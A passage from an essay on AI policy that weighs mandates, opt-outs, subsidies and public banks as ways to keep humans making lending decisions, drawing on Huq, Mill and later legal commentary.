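- **Individual treatment.** A machine can consider facts about a particular person, and a human can rely on statistics.
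- **Effects on society.** Cheap machine decisions may give governments and large companies too much power, but Huq thinks it would take "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals to correct this by asserting their rights.

He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, one that relies on sound data and meets industry standards. He thought machines were unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, and expected them to remain so for the foreseeable future. But he was writing in 2020 about tools that make statistical predictions, not systems that can discuss reasons.

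*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) agrees that the right has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity, and argues that the law should foster human agency in other ways. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, also agrees with Huq and suggests that the public may come to prefer decisions made by AI. If the lenders' owners came to prefer them too, they would have no use for a mandate.

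These criticisms weaken the case for a mandate less than the case for an individual right. Huq's doubt about scattered individuals almost supports a mandate, because a mandate binds a lender whether or not any applicant complains. He also accepts that human decisions may have benefits beyond the individual case, such as leaving room for the law to change, and that these could justify requiring human decisions in particular places. He is writing about government and does not consider firms that would keep humans making decisions if their rivals did.

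### Milder rules

A government that takes the liberty objection seriously can choose a rule that forbids less. The table shows how much profit a lender would still lose to a rival if it used officers for every loan and the rival delegated as much as the rule allowed. It assumes the loss of 4 is spread evenly over all applicants.

| Rule | Who gives something up | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nobody | 4 |
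| A human on request, and one applicant in ten asks | Lenders, slightly | 3.6 |
| A mandate that borrowers can waive, and seven in ten do | Lenders, for the other three | 2.8 |
| A subsidy of more than 2 for using officers | Taxpayers | 0, if both lenders value human decisions |
| A public bank with loan officers | Taxpayers | 4 or more |
| Human decisions in government only | Officials | 4 |
| A full mandate | Lenders, and borrowers who prefer AI | 0 |

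A right to a human on request respects both kinds of borrower. It also requires every lender to keep some loan officers, so none loses customers to competitors by doing so. But it does nothing for owners who want people to decide the other 90% of applications. If lenders can charge extra for a human decision, the right may become a luxury. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for human service that goes to the well-off while everyone else gets a machine. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes letting people challenge AI decisions after the fact. This would protect applicants from some mistakes, but automated lenders would still give the fastest first answer.

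Waivers bring back most of the competitive penalty, just as the individual opt-out can undo Europe's limit on working hours. Subsidies do better, because they can remove the penalty without forbidding anything. In the *Principles*, Mill was much more willing to accept government help than government commands, and he liked public services that compete with private ones without replacing them. A public bank with loan officers would fit this model and help borrowers who want a person to decide, though private lenders with officers might lose some customers to it. But as Mill noted, taxpayers have no choice about funding such help, so people who don't care who decides their loans would still have to contribute.

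In *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that a tax meant to discourage people from buying something differs from a ban "only in degree". For those who can't afford the higher price, it is a ban. Under a tax on delegating to AI, a borrower with little money might have to accept a loan officer's decision, while a richer one could pay extra for an AI's.

The liberty objection hardly applies to a rule that covers only public power. A judge or a benefits officer decides on behalf of others and has no personal claim to hand that power to a machine. Public agencies rarely lose business to faster rivals, but backlogs and budgets still give them reason to delegate. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which a human referee would review and sign. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.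 A rule for government would therefore still have to guard against officials signing rulings they have barely reviewed, and it would not change the position of the two lenders.
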